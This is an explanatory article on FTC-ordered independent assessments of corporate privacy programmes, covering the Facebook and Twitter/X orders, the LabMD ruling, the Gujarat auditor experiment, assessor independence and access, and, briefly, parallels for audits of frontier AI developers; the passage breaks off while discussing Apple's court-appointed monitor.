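# Independent Assessors of Company Privacy and Safety Programmes

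## What a regulator-ordered assessment is

A regulator-ordered assessment is a test by an outside professional, called an assessor, of whether a company is running the compliance programme a regulator required it to adopt. The company hires and pays the assessor, and the signed report goes to the regulator. In the United States, the best-documented examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces consumer-protection law. Typically, the company has misled users about how it handles their data or has protected the data badly. The assessor then tests its programme every two years, often for two decades.

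### How a consent order comes about

The FTC's authority in these cases comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, which covers most broken privacy promises. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

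The FTC (2025) describes the procedure in an overview of its powers. Staff investigate, usually out of public view. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint. The company can contest it before an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, or it can settle. A company that settles admits no liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to have a court review that order. The FTC publishes the proposed terms for comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make them final in a consent order. A company that breaks the order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and a federal court sets the amount. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *§ 1.98 Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the online edition of US federal regulations.

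Facebook, now Meta, has come under two such orders. In 2011 it signed the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* while expressly denying the allegations, and the FTC issued the order in July 2012 with a term of 20 years. In July 2019 the US government sued, alleging that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and about what outside companies could see, and had failed to maintain the privacy programme it had agreed to. Facebook settled again, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) replaced the old terms in April 2020, over the dissent of two commissioners. The new order also runs for 20 years, and that term restarts if the government sues over a violation.

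### What the company must build

Most of a consent order of this kind concerns the company's own programme, because the assessor needs a programme to test. Under the 2020 terms, Facebook had 180 days to set up a privacy programme and document it in writing. The document must cover the risks Facebook has found and the measures it has taken against them. It must also list any alternative measures Facebook knew of and explain why it rejected each one, which lets an outside reader challenge those reasons.

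Facebook must name qualified employees to be responsible for the programme, including its chief privacy officer for product. A committee of independent directors approves these officers, and the company needs a majority of the committee to remove them. At least once a year, Facebook must assess the risks to users' information in each area of its operations, from staff training to dealings with outside app developers. It must repeat the assessment within 30 days of confirming that an outside party has probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's rules.

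Each material risk must have a control, which is a measure that prevents or catches a failure (FTC orders use the word "safeguard"). Facebook may design some controls itself, but the FTC specified others. For example, before it launches any new or changed product, Facebook must conduct a privacy review and record what the reviewers decided. The company must also test its own controls every year and adjust the programme to the results. The assessor then tests the controls again, and part of the job is to judge whether the company's own testing is adequate.

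### What an assessment is not

A regulator-ordered assessment most closely resembles an audit of a listed company's financial controls, the procedures that keep errors out of its accounts. Much of the vocabulary also comes from accountants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* requires them to test both the design and the operation of those controls. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor's opinion covers whether the controls are effective as of year-end. An FTC assessment covers a period of time, so if a control worked only in the last month of a two-year period, the assessor has to report that it did not work for the other twenty-three months. A privacy programme also has no equivalent of the balances that an auditor can reconcile in a company's accounts.

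A regulator-ordered assessment also differs from a certification, in which a certifying body checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate that the company can show to customers. An assessor checks the company against the regulator's order against that company and does not issue a certificate. Both Facebook orders prohibit the company from misstating whether any outside privacy scheme certifies it.

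The assessor is a private professional, not a government inspector, and has no power to compel anyone. The assessor's access comes from duties that the order places on the company. The FTC keeps its own inspection powers under the 2020 order. It can demand sworn reports within 14 days, question witnesses under oath and send its staff to pose as ordinary consumers.

### Design, operation and reasonable assurance

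Suppose a company requires a privacy team to review each product before launch. If the review form has no question about which outside firms will receive the data, harmful launches will get through even when everyone follows the rule, so the control lacks design effectiveness. If the form is excellent but one launch in ten skips the review, the control lacks operating effectiveness because people did not follow it.

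Under an older PCAOB standard on financial controls, a control passes the operating test if it worked as designed and the person performing it had the authority and qualifications to do so. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness* (2026), a study guide for the US accountancy exam, adds that the control must have worked at the right frequency throughout the period. A good result on the operating test is no evidence that the control was well designed, and vice versa. A company can follow a useless procedure consistently and have good records of doing so.

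Assessors cannot check everything, so their conclusions come with a stated level of confidence, not a guarantee. Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two usual levels. *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, defines it as doing enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and stating the conclusion positively. How low is acceptable is a matter of professional judgement. Limited assurance, the lower level, involves less work and usually ends in a statement that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a problem.

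### How the FTC changed its wording

From the early 2000s, the FTC used much the same language in its data-security orders, and the 2012 Facebook order applied that model to privacy. The assessor had to describe the company's controls and explain why they suited a company of its size and activities and how they met the order's requirements. The assessor also had to certify that the controls were operating "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy throughout the period.

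This is a slightly odd use of the accountants' phrase, because "reasonable assurance" here describes what the controls do for users rather than how sure the assessor is. An assessor who followed accounting practice could end up with reasonable assurance that the controls gave reasonable assurance. More seriously, the clause provided for only one verdict. An honest assessor could presumably have refused to certify, but the FTC did not instruct assessors to look for what was missing or to name the evidence behind the certificate.

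The pressure to rewrite came partly from a case about LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. It exposed a 1,718-page file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. LabMD fought the FTC instead of settling. An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint, but in 2016 the commissioners overruled that decision and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Tjoflat (2018), writing for three judges in *LabMD, Inc. versus Federal Trade Commission*, threw out the order as unenforceable.

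The judge assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and asked only whether a court could enforce the remedy. He worked the answer out through an imagined hearing:

- The FTC complains that LabMD has not adopted some measure, x, and that its programme is therefore not reasonably designed.
- LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x. The FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees.
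- Nothing in the order tells the court which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence.
- If the court ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, it would be rewriting the order. Next would come y, and then z, until the court was managing LabMD's business on the FTC's behalf.

The maximum penalty at the time was $41,484 per violation or per day, and Tjoflat thought that punishing a company under such an imprecise order might deny it due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment, including fair notice of what the law demands. He indicated that the court would have upheld an order telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

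The ruling's reach is debatable. It concerned an order that LabMD had contested, whereas a company that signs a consent order gives up court review, so existing settlements stood. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2018), in a co-written blog post days after the decision, called it narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC. Even so, the language that failed in LabMD is very close to that of the 2012 Facebook order. Both called for safeguards appropriate to the company's size and complexity, the nature and scope of its activities and the sensitivity of the information. Had the FTC tried to enforce that part of the Facebook order in court, it could have faced the same disagreement between expert witnesses. Much like the imagined witnesses, an assessor who certified that a programme met such a standard was giving an opinion that nothing in the order could confirm or refute.

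New wording appeared in April 2019 in the FTC's settlements with ClixSense, which paid people to view advertisements, and i-Dressup, a games site for children. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Unixiz, Inc. d/b/a i-Dressup.com* (2019) highlighted new requirements that a senior officer certify compliance every year and that the companies not misrepresent facts to their assessors. It also promised that future orders would make assessors "accountable for providing meaningful, independent analysis". The settlements had already changed the assessor's task, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, which compared the new clauses with the old. Instead of describing, explaining and certifying, the assessor now had to determine whether the company had implemented the programme, assess how effective it was, and identify gaps or weaknesses.

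Seven companies, including the credit bureau Equifax, received orders of the new type that year. In a January 2020 blog post, a senior FTC official explained that the orders now named specific safeguards, such as encryption or yearly staff training, tied to the alleged failures. Assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling, interviews and document review, and keep their papers for the agency. Every two years, the FTC could also withhold approval from an assessor who had done poor work.

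The official gave both LabMD and a public hearing in December 2018 as background to the changes. LabMD explains the more specific safeguards well, but it explains the new demands on assessors much less well, because the judge objected to the vagueness of the programme and did not discuss outside assessors. The changes did not remove the need for judgement. The 2020 Facebook terms no longer define the privacy programme as "reasonably designed", and they contain many dates and concrete duties, but Facebook must still match its safeguards to the sensitivity of the data and the likelihood of harm, and someone has to decide whether it has done that well.

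The table sets out the main assessor clauses of the two Facebook orders. The 2012 column follows the terms that Facebook signed in 2011.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Qualified, objective, independent professional with at least three years in privacy and data protection | One or more qualified, objective, independent professionals; no minimum experience |
| Approval | FTC official, in his or her sole discretion | Committee of independent directors and FTC official |
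| Period covered | First 180 days, then every two years for 20 years | First 180 days, then every two years for 20 years |
| Main task | Describe the controls, explain why they are appropriate and sufficient, certify that they work | Determine whether the programme exists, assess the effectiveness of each part, identify gaps or weaknesses |
| Evidence | No clause on naming evidence | Name the specific evidence and explain why it is sufficient; no finding may rest primarily on management's assertions |
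| Company's duties to the assessor | No clause | Disclose all material facts, misrepresent none, and provide all relevant material not subject to a reasonable claim of privilege |
| Working papers | Facebook keeps the materials behind each assessment for three years | Assessor keeps relevant documents for five years and gives them to the FTC within ten days of a written request |
| Delivery to the FTC | First assessment automatically, later ones on request | Every assessment, within ten days of completion |
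| Removal of the assessor | No clause | Only with a majority vote of the independent directors' committee |

### Why the model now comes up for AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar written promises, mostly without a regulator first finding against them. Several have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it must do when a model reaches a stated risk threshold. Outsiders can read the framework but cannot see whether staff follow it when a model is launched, which is the problem the FTC's hired-assessor model was meant to solve. Laws and voluntary commitments of 2025 and 2026 now call for outside audits. The accountants' distinction applies to these audits under new names. A compliance review checks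 whether the developer follows its framework, and an adequacy review checks whether the framework would be good enough if followed. There is more for an adequacy review to examine here than there was at Facebook, because the FTC set the minimum contents of Facebook's programme, while an AI developer has usually written its own framework and can revise it.

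## Choosing, approving and removing the assessor

Facebook chooses and pays its own assessor. The FTC kept that arrangement in the 2020 order, but it gave an FTC official and a committee of independent directors the power to block the choice, and it made the assessor hard to dismiss.

### Who can block the choice at Facebook

Management first proposes an independent assessor. The FTC defined "independent director" in the order, but not "independent assessor". A large accounting or consulting firm may earn far more from other work for a company than from the assessment, and the order sets no limit on that other income.

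The independent directors' privacy committee must evaluate the assessor's independence, and a majority of its members must agree before Facebook can appoint anyone. This stops managers from hiring a friendly firm on their own authority. But the committee can only accept or refuse the names it receives, and its approval has to be "reasonable", which presumably means it needs a reason to refuse.

Executives might try to overcome the privacy committee's opposition by changing its members, so the FTC required a separate nominating committee, also made up of independent directors. The board can add or remove privacy committee members only on the nominating committee's recommendation. The nominating committee also decides whether a director has relationships that would interfere with independent judgement, so the privacy committee's independence depends a good deal on a few directors judging their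 colleagues correctly.

Facebook must also send the names and affiliations to the associate director for enforcement in the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, who has the authority to approve them. Facebook has to do this for each assessment, so an assessor who did careless work can lose the job after two years even if the company and its directors are satisfied. But the official cannot nominate anyone, and the order sets no criteria for refusing an assessor and no deadline for a decision. The 2020 order also omits the words "sole discretion", which were in the 2012 order and appeared again in the FTC's 2022 order against Twitter. It is unclear whether the omission gives Facebook more room to contest a refusal.

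Once the assessor has started work, Facebook can remove it only by a majority vote of the privacy committee, so an executive who dislikes a draft finding cannot dismiss the assessor. The protection is weaker between assessments, because Facebook can propose a different firm for the next two years. The committee could reject the new firm, but the order gives it no power to make Facebook propose the old one again. The order also has no clause on an assessor who resigns.

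The vetoes do little to limit the company's financial influence over the assessor. The order has no clause on how Facebook and the assessor agree the fee, so a company could negotiate a fee that covers very little testing. The assessor may also lose future fees if its report is harsh. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor expects to earn a profit of $1 million on each of the ten two-year assessments in a 20-year order, and that a harsh first report makes the company 20 percentage points more likely to replace it. With nine assessments left, the harsh report costs the assessor up to $1.8 million in expected profit. The need for FTC approval gives the assessor some incentive not to be too gentle, since it may also lose the work if the FTC notices that it was.

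### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effect of removing this incentive comes from pollution audits in India. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, required the plants that could pollute most to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid for the audit, much as Facebook does.

Working with the pollution board, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the other 233 they changed several things together:

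- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could neither pick its auditor nor drop one it disliked.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical teams went back to some of the plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' readings. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, part of an auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeat readings.

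Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for particulate matter (the solid particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent were. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was really too high.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. This means the false readings were partly due to the terms of the auditors' employment, not only to a few dishonest firms that stricter licensing could have excluded.

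Pollution from the treated plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from plant to plant). The average drop was modest, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the pollution board tended to reserve its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

### How far the result carries over

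An emission reading is unusually easy to check because the law sets a number and a second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. There is no such number for judging whether a privacy control is adequate for the sensitivity of the data. Two competent assessors might disagree in good faith, like the hypothetical expert witnesses in the LabMD case, and nobody could fairly penalise either of them for being wrong.

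Some parts of an assessment, however, can be checked by repeating them, like a smoke reading. Whether Facebook reviewed a product before launch is a matter of fact, so a second assessor could draw the same sample and count again. The FTC can get the material for such a check by demanding the assessor's working papers. It would learn much more from re-testing about whether controls operate than about whether they are well designed.

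The re-checks matter because independent pay does not by itself produce good work. A guaranteed flat fee removes an auditor's reason to flatter the plant, but gives the auditor no reason to make the effort of climbing the chimney. The experiment introduced random assignment and pooled pay together with the re-checks, so it cannot show how well either would work alone. A regulator that adopted these two without the re-checks, perhaps because the judgements were too subjective to re-check, would be relying on a combination the experiment did not test.

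The size of the effect may not carry over either. Many of the reports in Gujarat were almost entirely made up, whereas the large firms that assess technology companies have other clients and a reputation to protect. It would be rash to conclude that eight out of ten clean privacy assessments would become critical under a new system. The direction of the bias seems safest to generalise. When the audited company controls the next contract, assessors will tend to decide doubtful cases in its favour. Privacy work may have more doubtful cases than pollution work, and they are harder for an outsider to catch.

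### Other ways of appointing and paying

Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority to require a report on a bank, insurer or other regulated firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator often tells the regulated firm to commission the report, but must nominate or approve the skilled person. Since 2013, the regulator has also been able to hire the skilled person directly and recover the cost from the firm. It sets the scope of the review and keeps a panel of vetted candidates for different kinds of work.

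Direct appointment removes the incentive that distorted the Gujarat audits, because the skilled person's next contract depends on the regulator rather than the company. The regulator can also look for particular expertise instead of waiting for the company to propose someone. But it has to run the selection and manage the contract, and it may not have the staff to do so. The company pays for a review whose scope and price it does not control. Direct appointment also creates a new source of bias, because a skilled person who wants more work from the regulator may find it easier to report problems than to report that all is well. Appointments can also become political. In 2024 a US federal judge rejected a plea deal for the aircraft maker Boeing partly because of how the government proposed to choose the company's monitor.

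Random assignment takes the choice away from both the company and the regulator. It worked in Gujarat because the state had hundreds of plants and a supply of auditors who could do roughly the same job. Few firms could assess a company of Facebook's size, and some of those would already work for it. Choosing at random from four vetted firms would still stop the company from rewarding a lenient report with another contract, but it might replace an assessor who had spent two years learning how the company's systems work.

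Paying assessors from a common pool changes how they are paid without changing who chooses them. Companies pay into a fund, and the fund pays each assessor at a set rate, so no company can cut the fee after a bad report. This requires enough companies to share the cost and a fair way to divide it, which anyone designing a system of AI audits would also have to work out. The FTC writes its orders one company at a time, and the companies' programmes vary widely in size, so a flat rate like the one used in Gujarat would not work. A single company could get some of the benefit by depositing the whole fee with a third party before the assessment begins, though someone would still have to decide how large a fee was enough.

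Rotation requires the assessor to leave after a fixed time. This limits how much future income a firm can lose by being honest, and a successor may notice things its predecessor had stopped seeing. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years but lets the audit firm stay, while EU law generally requires companies to change firms after ten years. But rotation doesn't change who chooses the successor, and an assessor is easiest to mislead in its first year. Neither the Facebook order nor the Twitter order has a rotation clause, though the FTC could get much the same result at Facebook by refusing to approve the same firm too many times in a row.

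The cheapest way to improve the FTC's orders is probably to let the company keep choosing its assessor, but within limits. The agency could publish a list of acceptable assessors, set the minimum scope before anyone agrees a fee, and have a second firm repeat a randomly chosen part of the testing. The company could still pick the most lenient firm on the list, but that firm would know that another might redo its work.

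### Ernst & Young and the FTC's pressure on an assessor

All of these reforms protect the assessor from the company. In the dispute over Twitter, now called X, the company complained about pressure from the regulator.

Twitter agreed to a new 20-year FTC order in May 2022 and paid a $150 million penalty. The FTC had accused it of targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied to secure their accounts. The order gives the assessor fewer protections than Facebook's does. An FTC official approves each assessor, but the order does not require a committee of independent directors and has no clause on removing the assessor.

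Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and became its sole director. Even if the FTC had copied the committee clauses from the Facebook order, the committee would have had no members unless Musk appointed new directors. The chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned within two weeks of the takeover. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY), then the assessor, resigned in early 2023, more than halfway through the first assessment year.

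David Roque of EY gave sworn testimony in June 2023, and X Corp. has relied on it ever since. According to the company's *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), he testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work had started. He also testified that FTC staff gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out, conveyed that they expected EY to find deficiencies, and warned of very significant follow-up if certain findings were missing from the report.

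In July 2023 X asked the federal court in San Francisco for relief from the order and for protection from the FTC's demands for information. The Justice Department replied that the FTC had good reason to scrutinise the company more closely, given its mass layoffs and the loss of the executives responsible for privacy and security. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied X's motion in November 2023, which left the order in force.

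Roque's testimony should be taken seriously because neither X nor the FTC employed him. But the quotations come from one party's brief, with some words cut and others added in brackets, and they mix two kinds of conduct that should be kept separate. It is ordinary supervision for a regulator to tell an assessor which procedures to carry out. UK regulators do this openly when they set the scope of a skilled-person review, and without it an assessor could choose the easiest tests. The report loses its value if the regulator dictates the findings, because readers can't know whether a reported weakness came from the evidence or from the regulator.

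The warning about follow-up lies somewhere in between. In a footnote to the same petition, X Corp. quotes Roque as confirming that many of the executives who knew the programmes had left, along with "the entire internal audit team" and the compliance functions. X cites this to show how completely the company has changed, but it also helps the FTC, because a regulator that knew about the departures would be right to ask hard questions about a report that found no weaknesses. The FTC could have asked them without predicting the answer, for example by sending EY the list of tests in writing and waiting for the results.

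Giving the regulator more power over the appointment would make this problem worse. Twitter had hired EY, so EY could present itself as standing between the two sides. If the FTC had hired EY directly, X could have argued much more easily that the agency had bought EY's findings. Under either system, a written scope and a record of every conversation about findings, open to both the regulator and the company, would protect the assessor.

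The FTC then approved the consulting firm FTI as EY's successor. FTI has completed two assessments and, according to X Corp., found no material noncompliance. The public version of the petition redacts some of what FTI wrote, including the standards on which X based its programme, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the assessments were.

### The cost of assessments and X's petition to end its order

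X went back to the FTC on 15 May 2026 and asked it to cancel the 2022 order, or to end it by 31 December 2026. One of its main arguments is that the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022. Each assessment involves months of review and hundreds of interviews and requests for evidence, and the reports run to hundreds of pages. X also argues that privacy laws in Europe, California and elsewhere already require most of the same work, and that the order takes engineers away from building AI.

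The company's head of privacy, Joshua Harris, broke the figure down in a sworn declaration. Legal and auditor fees came to about $15.6 million, and staff spent about 13,000 hours, worth roughly $1 million, on work that the order required. Harris did not separate the auditors' fees from the lawyers', and X had also answered more than 200 demands for information by mid-2023, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money went on assessments and how much on dealing with the FTC directly. The staff hours come to about 3,250 a year, less than two full-time jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order is holding back American AI.

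Three senators replied to the cost argument in a letter of 22 July 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They put the cost at around $4.25 million a year and compared it with the $44 billion that Musk agreed to pay for a company he knew to be under the order. The annual cost is about 0.01 per cent of that price. This shows that X can afford the assessments, but not that they are worth the money. The senators' better argument is that the FTC required outside assessment because Twitter had already broken its own promises, so X's assurance that its privacy programme would survive without the order cannot replace that assessment.

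For the company, $17 million is worth spending if it lowers the chance of another $150 million penalty, like the one in 2022, by about 11 percentage points. Nobody has published evidence on whether assessments have an effect of that size. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to users, which is the reason for having assessments.

The cost objection is stronger when applied to the length of these orders. *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026) describes a comment that the law firm Kelley Drye filed on the petition. The comment criticised the FTC's 20-year default, which it said the agency had not meaningfully revisited in decades. Twitter's order requires an assessment of the full programme every two years, however well the previous one went. A company with several clean assessments could reasonably ask for a lighter one, and return to the full version after an incident or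 a change of management. But X is a poor test case for early release, since it replaced most of its senior privacy staff during the order's first year.

X's other arguments concern the order as a whole. The FTC can reopen an order if changes in fact or law, or the public interest, require it. X says the company that signed the order no longer exists. It also cites a January 2026 ruling by a California appeals court that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the use of contact details for advertising. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review that case, but only on the question of who may sue. X also cites the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the FTC to look for orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

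The senators answered that the FTC had written "successors and assigns" into the order, and that X had kept Twitter's users and their data. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, likewise argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that a company should not escape its privacy obligations by changing its name. In reply to the AI argument, Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, said that X had already used hundreds of millions of posts to train AI models without meaningful consent, and so now has a further motive to misuse data.

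The FTC (2026) invited public comment on the petition. An Iowa-led coalition of 12 states supported X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Rohit Chopra, who had dissented from the 2020 Facebook order as a commissioner, urged the agency to refuse what he called a "pardon", Konnath (2026) reports in *FTC Must Deny Musk 'Pardon' For X's Violations, Chopra Says*.

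The petition was still pending when the senators wrote in late July. The commissioners decide whether to grant it, and by that summer the FTC had only two commissioners for its five seats. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy* explains that the agency cannot act on a 1–1 vote, as happened that July when the two members disagreed about a merger. A tie on X's petition would leave the order in force, and X would owe another assessment for the two years ending in May 2027.

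## What the assessor must be allowed to see

An assessor with secure pay and a supportive board committee can still fail if the company controls what the assessor sees. In the 2020 Facebook order, the FTC tried to prevent this with two duties, one about facts and one about documents.

Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, whether or not the assessor asks about them, and must not misrepresent any of them, even by implication. The duty also binds employees and outside lawyers who have received notice of the order. For example, if engineers know that a deletion tool skipped one database for six months, Facebook has to tell the assessor. The ban on implied misrepresentation would presumably also cover a manager who picks out twenty tidy files and lets the assessor think they are typical.

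Facebook must also hand over everything relevant that it holds or controls, unless it has a reasonable claim of privilege, the legal right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. This exception applies to documents and does not appear in the duty to disclose facts, so Facebook may be able to withhold a lawyer's memo about the deletion tool, but it must still disclose that the tool failed.

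### Reports that arrive without a request

The assessor receives some information on a fixed schedule. For each new or changed product that poses a material privacy risk, Facebook must write a privacy review statement. The statement describes the data involved, what Facebook will tell users, how they will consent, the risks, and the safeguards. Like the written programme, it also lists the safeguards that Facebook rejected, such as collecting less data, and explains why.

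Every quarter, a Facebook compliance officer must send the assessor and the chief executive a report with a summary of these statements, a full copy of each one, and a list of all the quarter's privacy decisions, including those on lower-risk products. The statements and the list must reach the assessor at least 21 days before the quarterly meeting of the independent directors' privacy committee, and the summary at least 14 days before. The assessor may therefore have a week with the original statements before receiving management's summary, and can then check whether management has played anything down.

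These reports cover only products that went through review. A feature that a team launched without telling the privacy staff would not appear in them, so the assessor also needs the engineers' own launch records.

Facebook must send an incident report to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of verifying an incident, and must update it every 30 days until it has finished investigating and fixing the problem. The first 30 days start at verification, which may be much later than discovery, although the law firm Hunton (2019) summarised the deadline as 30 days from discovery. The duty covers only incidents in which outsiders, such as app developers, misuse the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's platform terms. These incidents also trigger a new risk assessment. The definition would usually exclude a bug in Facebook's own code or an employee who snoops on a former partner.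 The assessor learns of those excluded incidents only through the general duties, which leave Facebook to decide first whether an incident is material.

The monthly updates address an earlier failure at Facebook. In December 2015, the company learned from press reports that a developer had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. *Attorney General vs. Facebook, Inc* (Kafker, 2021), a ruling by Massachusetts's highest court, recounts that Facebook accepted assurances that the data had been deleted. In 2018, journalists revealed that it had not been. Under the 2020 terms, an assessor receiving these updates could have asked how anyone had confirmed the deletion.

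### Privilege works in one direction

Facebook may withhold privileged material from the assessor, but the assessor must give the FTC everything it requests. The assessor must keep its papers for five years and cannot refuse to hand them over on grounds of confidentiality, trade secrets, attorney–client privilege or work product, which protects documents prepared because of expected litigation.

In its January 2020 blog post, the FTC explained that its staff can investigate compliance better when they have access to working papers. Under the court order that accompanied the settlement (FTC, 2019), Facebook must also give the Justice Department copies of the assessment documents that the FTC requests.

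Anything Facebook shows the assessor may end up with the government, which gives people reasons to be less frank. An engineer who thinks a control is failing may hesitate to tell an assessor who is taking notes. A company might willingly show an outside expert its lawyers' blunt review of a weak product, but not if the expert has to pass it on. Sharing the review could also waive legal privilege and let private litigants obtain it, and Facebook faced at least 65 lawsuits over Cambridge Analytica and related matters before the end of 2019. The assessor has a motive to write less down too, since the FTC may later read its interview notes for signs of careless work.

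Letting the assessor keep secrets from the FTC would probably be worse, because the agency could no longer repeat the assessor's tests or see what the report left out. The more serious weakness is that the order does not require Facebook to list the documents it withholds from the assessor. Such a list, called a privilege log, normally gives each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the reason for withholding it. Without a log, the assessor cannot tell how much is missing.

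### How a company routes an investigation through lawyers

Before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had a team that policed outside apps. The team took action against about 370,000 apps in 2017, and lawyers did not generally lead its work. In March 2018, Facebook started a separate investigation to find other apps that had misused data. The law firm Gibson Dunn and Facebook's in-house lawyers designed and managed this investigation, and Gibson Dunn hired the outside technical experts. The investigation reviewed millions of apps and involved up to 300 people at times.

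Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress about the investigation and promised to notify everyone affected by any misuse. But when the Massachusetts attorney general asked in November 2018 which apps the investigators had singled out, Facebook claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected the answer.

A lower-court judge thought that the investigation merely continued Facebook's ordinary policing of apps, and ordered the company to comply for the most part. The high court instead accepted that Facebook had prepared the material because of expected litigation. But Kafker held that attorney–client privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so Facebook could not make facts about apps secret by having lawyers collect them. The attorney general also overcame the work-product protection for factual material by showing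 a substantial need for it. The lower court still had to separate those facts from the lawyers' opinions.

The court required a detailed privilege log for internal messages about the apps. Facebook had by then provided one log that covered 40,108 documents in just seven categories, and another with 947 entries.

The ruling also contains the best argument for protecting such investigations, which is that opening them to outsiders would "effectively penalize" an institution for taking legal advice on how to obey the law. A company that expects regulators to use its lawyers' findings against it may prefer not to look for problems. But it can have its engineers establish which apps took which data and keep ordinary records that an assessor can read, while its lawyers separately advise on what those facts mean for its liability.

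If Facebook refuses to hand over an investigation report, the assessor can ask for a table of the apps, the data they obtained and the number of users affected. The attorney general likewise offered to accept a spreadsheet of facts instead of the original documents.

One could also argue that Facebook cannot withhold work product from the assessor at all, because the clause on the assessor's papers lists work product and attorney–client privilege separately, while Facebook's exception mentions only privilege. But the order gives the assessor no procedure for contesting a refusal. Even the attorney general, who could go to court, waited about 14 months for a first ruling, more than half of a two-year assessment period.

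### A working access list

The order has no clause on accounts in Facebook's systems or on private interviews, so the assessor should settle the form of access in writing before agreeing a fee. The list below turns the general duties into specific requests.

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read-only accounts in the systems for privacy reviews, product launches and data permissions | The assessor can find a record directly instead of receiving a copy that someone has selected |
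| Logs of who changed a record and when | A form that staff completed the day after launch may look perfect without its history |
| Interviews with staff of the assessor's choice, without a manager present | Staff can describe how they work when the written procedure is too slow or makes no sense |
| Full incident files, including suspicions that staff closed without confirming | The 30-day reports begin only after confirmation |
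| Rejected and withdrawn product proposals | If reviewers almost never refuse or change anything, the review may be a formality |
| Documents that call compliance into question | Facebook must retain such documents for five years under the order |
| A record of every refused or delayed request | The assessor and the FTC can see a pattern that no single refusal would reveal |

The assessor needs to ask specifically for rejected proposals, because the order requires a description of each reviewed product only if Facebook launched it. If reviewers rejected a lower-risk idea, the only record of it may be a line in the quarterly list of decisions.

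Interviews may take more negotiation. The FTC's own staff can interview any Facebook employee who agrees, and the employee may bring a lawyer. An assessor could ask for the same terms, but should find out whether the lawyer represents the employee or the company, because employees may be as reluctant to speak in front of a company lawyer as in front of a manager. An assessor with a system account might see users' personal data, but Facebook can hide names and messages that the test does not require. Access to AI models raises harder security problems.

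The assessor should keep the record of requests itself, with the date of each request, the date and content of the reply, and any reason for refusal. The record then becomes part of the assessor's working papers, which the FTC can demand.

### Signs that access is failing

In 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to fix the prices of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor Apple's antitrust policies and training. His formal access rights were clearer than those of Facebook's assessor. He could interview any Apple employee on reasonable notice and copy any document, and Apple had ten days to object in writing to anything he did.

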